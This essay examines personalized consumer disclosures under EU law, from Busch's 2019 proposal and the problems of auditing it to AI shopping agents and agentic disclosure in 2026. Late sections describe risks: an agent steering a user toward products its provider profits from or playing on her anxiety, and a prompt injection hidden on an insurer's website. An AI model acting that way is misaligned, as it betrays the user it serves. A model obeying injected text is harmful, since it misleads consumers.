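Asking consumers to consent to profiling raises the same problem that personalized disclosures are meant to solve. Someone must first explain the profiling to them, and that explanation is itself a privacy notice. If people click through such notices without taking them in, as the experiments suggest, many will enter Busch's system without knowing it.

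Specht-Riemenschneider and Görgen, who do not discuss Busch's essay, also conclude that personalized information duties are lawful with informed consent. They give accuracy more attention than Busch does. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, but people grow older, learn things and change their minds, so an accurate personality profile would take great effort to maintain. People must also be able to see why the system put them in a category and to object. Busch's learning system would help keep profiles accurate, but only by continuing to observe people.

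Their main objection is social. They cite research that used an average of 68 Facebook "likes" per person to predict whether users were homosexual, with 88 per cent accuracy, and whether they were Democrats or Republicans, with 85 per cent. They argue that misuse becomes more likely as companies use such profiles more widely. They suggest banning any other use of a disclosure profile, even if the consumer agrees. That ban would do little about the profiles in Busch's scheme, which companies have already built for advertising. His scheme would give those profiles a respectable purpose and make them harder to abolish.

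As a further safeguard, Specht-Riemenschneider and Görgen favour personal information management systems, services that store a user's settings and select or simplify information accordingly. Only the service would know the user's preferences, and the EU's Data Governance Act would subject it to security requirements. But they complain that the act imposes extensive duties on such services without giving anyone an incentive to provide these services.

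Such a service resembles Busch's privacy assistant, and it would give a consumer tailored information without her having to shop at the most intrusive retailer. But it can use only the information she provides. Someone who does not know that travel insurance can exclude whole countries will not ask to see the exclusions, whereas a company with her card records could alert her.

In *Personalized Privacy*, Birnhack (2020) objects on privacy grounds to Porat and Strahilevitz's personalized default rules. He denies that privacy necessarily conflicts with efficiency and innovation, and criticizes them for focusing on data collection and neglecting what happens to the data afterwards. He understands privacy as the power and legal right to control what happens to data about oneself. But he sees a possible use for their proposal in deciding what happens to a person's digital data after death.

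Birnhack was not writing about Busch, but his argument reveals a weakness in the double opt-in. Busch treats privacy as something consumers trade for relevance, and he gives them one choice, at the start. With control in Birnhack's sense, a cardholder could also decide whether the company may pass her travel history to an insurer or keep it after showing the warning. The GDPR gives her some of this control because she can withdraw her consent, but she would then also lose the tailored warnings.

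### Auditing a notice that varies from person to person

An official can check a standard disclosure by comparing it with the list of required information in the law. This is even easier when the law prescribes a form, as EU law does for consumer credit. In Germany, competitors and consumer associations make the same comparison and take offenders to court.

A personalized notice can't be checked by reading it alone. Suppose the law required a card company to highlight an exclusion for every consenting customer whose records showed at least two trips to the country in the past two years. Five invented customers show what an inspector would face:

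| Customer | Information held by the company | Notice shown | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Three trips to Iraq | Exclusion highlighted | Correct |
| Bernd | Three trips to Libya | Ordinary text | Breach: the company ignored its own data |
| Clara | No trips, because she used another bank's card in Libya | Ordinary text | Correct, although she needed the warning |
| David | Three orders from an Iraqi online shop, recorded as trips | Exclusion highlighted | Error in the data |
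| Eva | Three trips to Iraq, but no consent to profiling | Ordinary text | Correct |

Bernd, Clara and Eva saw the same text, but only Bernd's notice broke the law. A consumer association with copies of all three could not tell which one was unlawful. Busch therefore thinks monitoring by private bodies would become much harder and "maybe even impossible". He proposes that a public authority regularly audit the algorithms, inspecting both the personalization system and its data. The audit would test whether the system applies the criteria in the law, which would expose Bernd's case, and whether the data are valid and unbiased, which would expose David's. Clara's case would pass because the company could not have known about her trips.

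*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of audit. A "Bobby" audit checks a definite condition. For example, an inspector could enter 1,000 fictitious customers with two trips to Libya and count how many got no highlighted warning. A "Sherlock" audit is an open-ended investigation, in which investigators might examine whether the system makes more mistakes about immigrants than about other customers. Both kinds require a right to audit, granted by law or by the company. Auditors without one risk prosecution, which is a further obstacle for consumer associations.

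The timing of audits matters too. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) distinguish checks before training an algorithm, between training and deployment, and after deployment. Approval before deployment would not be enough for Busch's system, because it goes on learning. His randomized trials also complicate audits because they deliberately show different notices to similar people, so Bernd's missing warning might be part of an experiment. The company would have to record which version of the system chose each notice and whether the customer was in a trial.

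The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, reported in 2022 that many regulators already had powers to audit algorithms in investigations, and that some of its members had done so in cases that led to enforcement action.

Private enforcers may also keep a larger role than Busch expected. In *Lindenapotheke*, a case brought by a rival pharmacist, the Court held that national law may allow competitors to sue over breaches of the GDPR. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, a commentary on the judgment, notes that the Court had already accepted actions by consumer associations without a mandate from the people affected. It adds that a Dutch court had refused to let competitors rely on the GDPR, so the position varies between countries. An outsider can see whether a shop asks for explicit consent, but to find out whether the warnings are right, an association would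 need customers like Bernd to request their data from the company and share it, which is slow but possible.

Audits come last among the practical questions in the 2019 essay. Busch (2020) gave enforcement more space in his chapter for Busch and De Franceschi's handbook *Algorithmic regulation and personalized law* (2020). Compliance and enforcement take up the chapter's whole second part. He warns against the "false promise" that personalized law will bring "perfect enforcement", and says that such law may be harder to enforce than uniform rules. He also calls for a regulatory framework to make the algorithms accountable.

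Besides disclosures on digital marketplaces, the chapter covers discrimination in the sharing economy and traffic flow in smart cities. Mistakes in a personalized traffic rule could have more direct consequences than mistakes in a disclosure, because the rule determines what a driver may do. The problem Casey and Niblett raise, of how to tell people their own rules, would also arise again.

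## Reception and the turn to consumers' own AI agents, 2019 to 2026

Later scholars have mostly cited Busch's 2019 essay for an example or a single point, and few have argued with it. *Tailor-made Consumer Protection* (2021), by Joasia Luzak, a consumer lawyer at the University of Exeter, comes closest to his proposal. Luzak cites the essay once for its examples of tailored product information and once for the flaws of current personalization technology. Those flaws are one of her reasons for introducing tailored information in stages.

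In the first stage, online traders would write several versions of their mandatory information, each for a group of consumers with a known vulnerability. These would include at least the groups that EU law already treats as vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. The versions would differ mainly in presentation. A young adult might see "We offer three types of delivery: regular, express and low-cost", with links to the conditions, while an older customer would see all the conditions at once. In the second stage, each customer would get an individual version. A bookshop that knew a customer read on a Kindle would start with the books that work on it. In both stages, anyone could open the other versions.

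That safeguard is weaker than it looks because, as Luzak herself notes, most consumers stay with whatever they see first. Ready-made versions would still make enforcement easier, since an inspector could read all of them and then check only who received which.

Luzak's sources of data are harder to defend. She suggests that shops could recognize returning customers by radio tags in loyalty cards or by their faces, and argues that the GDPR would not apply if the shop did not identify them. But the GDPR treats singling a person out as a way of identifying them, and it gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people. Luzak also doesn't discuss the ethics of her proposal, although a shop that sorted its customers by credulity would have a list of the people who are easiest to mislead.

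Davola, Querci and Romani (2023), in *No Consumer Is an Island*, cite Busch's essay only in passing, as part of the debate about profiling, but their main argument applies to it. They object that disclosure rules, including the personalized ones that Ben-Shahar, Porat and Strahilevitz favour, tell each consumer only about her own dealings with a company. People also learn by watching others, which is difficult when they cannot see what other customers are offered. Davola, Querci and Romani therefore propose "relational" disclosure, which lets consumers compare.

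Davola and colleagues tested the idea on 241 Americans who liked comedies and disliked horror films. All of them saw the home page of an invented streaming service. One group saw only recommendations that matched their tastes, while the other also saw films recommended to people with different tastes. On a seven-point scale, the second group rated its understanding of the algorithm about 0.7 points higher. Its average willingness to keep providing data was 4.98, compared with 4.62 in the first group.

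The experiment measured only whether people felt they understood the algorithm. If they were wrong, the new format persuaded them to give up more data but did not inform them, which would suit the company better than the consumer. Relational disclosure could still help the first-time traveller whom Busch's insurance warning would miss, because she might notice that the company had warned other customers about Libya.

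The legal scholars who openly disagree with Busch want to use algorithms to draft and test disclosure rules. They think tailoring notices to individuals may be disproportionate, because it requires personal data and makes it harder for consumers to compare products. They would instead tailor notices to groups, with very simple, intermediate and detailed versions. Consumers, companies and a regulator would test the versions together. Each consumer would start with the intermediate version and could switch.

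The point about comparison is somewhat persuasive for insurance. Two insurers with different data about the same traveller would highlight different exclusions, so she could not tell from the highlighted text which policy was better. The point is weak for a message telling her that software will run on her computer. None of these scholars discusses the double opt-in, the most distinctive part of Busch's legal design.

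### Ben-Shahar and Porat's book

Ben-Shahar and Porat's *Personalized Law* (2021), the first book on the subject, devotes only about four of its more than 200 pages to mandated disclosures. The book's description gives the example of a loan disclosure that fits the borrower's needs and comes in a format suited to his mental capacity. According to the summary of the relevant chapter, *Personalized Regulatory Techniques*, personalized default rules would match people's preferences better than uniform ones, while personalized disclosures only "stand a chance of being more useful to people".

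Ben-Shahar and Porat argue in their book that warnings matched to people's different risks protect everyone better than uniform warnings do. In 2014 Ben-Shahar had written that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The two positions are compatible if he meant only uniform disclosures, which is how he and Schneider had defined their target. But he also wrote that disclosure had failed "in method after method", and tailoring is one more method. Even so, he can support personalized disclosures without expecting much of them, because he and Porat claim only that they work better than uniform ones, which he considers useless.

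He is also cautious about social media data, one of the sources Busch suggested. In a later chapter he considers using such data to tailor contracts but, as Goanta (2024) notes in *Radical Reforms*, immediately qualifies how useful they are.

The book has attracted more direct criticism than Busch's essay. *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024), a comment on the book, argues that uniform rules can protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect, while personalization undermines the social enforcement of rights. This criticism also applies to Busch's scheme, as its problems with private enforcement show.

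### From tailored notices to agentic disclosures

Busch revised his design when AI agents began to shop for consumers. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, such as comparing insurance policies and buying one. In *Consumer Law for AI Agents* (2025), Busch asked whether EU consumer law, which assumes that humans decide what to buy, was ready for such agents. He connected this question with personalized law in March 2026 in *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law*, a post on an Oxford law blog. That July, he discussed the risks at more length in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include companies, regulators and universities.

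Busch now responds to the complaint that disclosures overload consumers by arguing that disclosures read by AI agents need not be short, because an agent can read far more than a person and pick out what matters to its user. In his terms, earlier proposals relied on "centralized supply-side personalization by traders or regulators". Agents would allow "decentralized demand-side personalization", in which the consumer's own software selects the relevant information.

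Busch prefers that lawmakers respond to AI agents by making traders disclose more, in a detailed and structured form written for machines, which he calls agentic disclosure. Lawmakers could instead reduce disclosure duties, on the ground that agents can learn about products from reviews, expert reports and comparison sites, but Busch objects that consumers would then depend heavily on the quality of their agents. More disclosure makes sense for facts that reviewers seldom collect, such as every exclusion in an insurance policy. It also reverses part of his 2019 plan, in which the trader would send a shorter text. Now the trader's text would grow and only the agent's summary would be short.

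Many consumers already use AI when they shop, mostly for advice. The CERRE paper cites a McKinsey survey in which 46 per cent of EU consumers used AI tools to discover products and 63 per cent used them to compare offers or learn about features. Neither figure measures how many would let an agent buy for them.

CERRE says that several of its members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series the paper belongs to. It adds that these members are not responsible for the contents and that its own work is academically independent. Companies that may provide agents, or sell to them, have an interest in rules that help this market grow, and Busch asks for legal certainty for them as well as for consumers. But he also asks for duties that would restrict agent providers, so the paper does not simply repeat what those companies might want.

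### One insurance policy under both designs

Suppose Maria's credit card company offers her a travel insurance policy that excludes Libya. She has never been there, but her calendar shows a flight to Tripoli next month that her employer booked. Under the 2019 design, the company's software would find no trips to Libya in her card records, so it would show her the ordinary text, and she would probably miss the exclusion. Under the 2026 design, the company would publish a complete list of excluded countries, and her agent would compare it with her calendar and warn her or look for another policy.

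| | 2019 design | 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data about Maria | The card company | Her agent's provider, or her own device |
| Who selects what she sees | The card company's software, under criteria set by law | Her agent |
| What the company discloses | Ordinary text, with the exclusion highlighted for some customers | The full list of exclusions, readable by software |
| What an authority checks | The company's algorithm and customer data | The company's list, and separately the agent's choices |
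| Who bears the loss if she gets no warning | Maria, unless the company ignored data it held | Unsettled between Maria, the agent's provider and the company |

Busch does not describe audits for the 2026 design or liability for the 2019 design, so those two entries are inferences. He finds that EU consumer law gives little guidance on how to divide losses caused by agents.

The new design would help people like Maria whose plans don't show up in a company's records. It would also undo much of the damage that personalized notices do to private enforcement, because every agent would receive the same list of exclusions, and a competitor or a consumer association could again compare that list with the policy and the law. But the agent's selection would be as hard to check as the card company's was, and the authority would have to investigate a different business.

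The card company would no longer need to profile Maria to personalize her warnings, which removes the main reason for the double opt-in. Her agent would still need information about her trip, however. Unless the agent keeps its data on her device, "demand-side" personalization means that another company holds the data, and an agent with access to her calendar, email and purchases may have more information about her than any retailer does.

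People without agents would still need a notice they can read. Busch expects unaided shoppers, shoppers who use AI for advice and fully autonomous agents to coexist, so traders would have to supply information for both people and machines.

If Maria lets her agent buy without asking her, she may never see a disclosure. Like the privacy assistants of 2019, the agent would both prepare and make the decision. Busch suggests stricter design requirements for agents that act alone, and "circuit-breakers" that would require a person to reconfirm purchases above a certain price or of certain products. A price limit might not protect Maria, because a cheap policy can leave her with a very large hospital bill.

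### The risks of relying on an agent

Some agents will be better than others. Suppose 1,000 people in Maria's position use an agent that misses the exclusion in 1 per cent of cases, and another 1,000 use a cheaper agent that misses it in 20 per cent. Ten people in the first group and 200 in the second would unknowingly travel without cover. Busch raises unequal quality as a reason not to cut disclosure duties, but more disclosure would solve only part of the problem. A clearly structured list would help the weaker agent find the exclusion, though people using that agent would still have no easy way to tell how good it was.

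An agent might also steer Maria towards an insurance policy that its provider sells or earns commission on. Busch points out that she can't normally see how the agent reaches its decisions, which makes such steering harder to detect than a biased search ranking, where EU law already requires some transparency. He suggests "loyalty by design" obligations and disclosure of any commercial relationship that could influence the agent. Model rules published by the European Law Institute in 2025 would also require providers to disclose conflicts of interest.

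Disclosure is a poor remedy in this case. The notice about the agent's interests would have to reach Maria herself, who is unlikely to read it, and she could hardly rely on the same agent to tell her how seriously to take it. Her protection would therefore have to come mainly from the duty of loyalty.

The more information an agent has about its user, the better it can manipulate her. For example, it might use messages showing that she is nervous about a trip to sell her travel insurance she doesn't need. The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative uses of AI, but Busch considers the wording vague and its application to shopping untested.

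Sellers can manipulate agents too. Busch thinks agents are probably immune to emotional advertising and may be less susceptible to countdown timers, although he calls this benefit "plausible but unproven". But someone can change how an agent classifies an image by altering it in ways that no person would notice. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides commands in material that the agent reads, such as an instruction on an insurer's website to describe the policy as valid in every country. EU consumer law has well-developed rules against designs that manipulate people, but Busch finds no provision in it that protects agents against such tricks. The European Law Institute's model rules would fill this gap by forbidding businesses to design their websites in ways likely to distort an agent's work.

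Busch also proposes "compliance by protocol". Agents increasingly deal with shops through shared technical standards, without loading a web page, so rules about the size or position of a warning are irrelevant to them. He argues that compliance could become largely self-enforcing if the standard made the required information a mandatory element. Software could then detect missing information, but not false information. For example, it can reject an insurance offer with an empty field for excluded countries, but it can't tell from the field alone whether the list is right. P3P, the earlier standard for machine-readable privacy policies, had the same problem.

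### The law by December 2026

Busch cites two EU laws as signs that disclosure rules are adapting to machines, but he does not claim to have inspired either. Article 14(1) of the Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries, such as social networks and marketplaces, to publish, in an "easily accessible and machine-readable format", the restrictions they place on what users post or upload. This duty would not make Maria's card company publish its list of excluded countries.

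The digital product passport is closer to what he has in mind. It is an electronic file on a product's materials, manufacture, repair and recycling. Few shoppers would read one in full, but an agent could search many of them to find, for example, a washing machine with replaceable parts. The EU's Ecodesign for Sustainable Products Regulation makes the passport mandatory for different product categories between 2026 and 2030. The regulation covers physical goods but not insurance or other services.

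Busch hopes that the Digital Fairness Act, a planned reform of EU consumer law, will make EU consumer law "agent-ready". According to the CERRE paper, the European Commission was still preparing its proposal in July 2026 and expected to publish it in the third quarter. Busch thought it would probably amend selected parts of existing laws. Even on that timetable, the European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree to the proposal, which usually takes more than a year, so consumers could not yet rely on it in December 2026.

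Privacy law has gone further with automated signals, which perform some of the functions Busch assigned to privacy assistants. California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat a signal from a consumer's browser as a valid request not to sell or share her data. From January 2027, a state law signed in October 2025 will require browser makers to offer a setting that sends this signal. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that websites accept machine-readable consent and refusal, and that browser makers, except small and medium-sized companies, let users send them.

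Efforts to let browsers communicate privacy choices began well before Busch's essay, and these measures continue them. They are simpler than the assistants he describes. A browser that sends the same refusal to every site needs no profile of its user, but it can't express the wishes of someone who would share her data for research and not for marketing.
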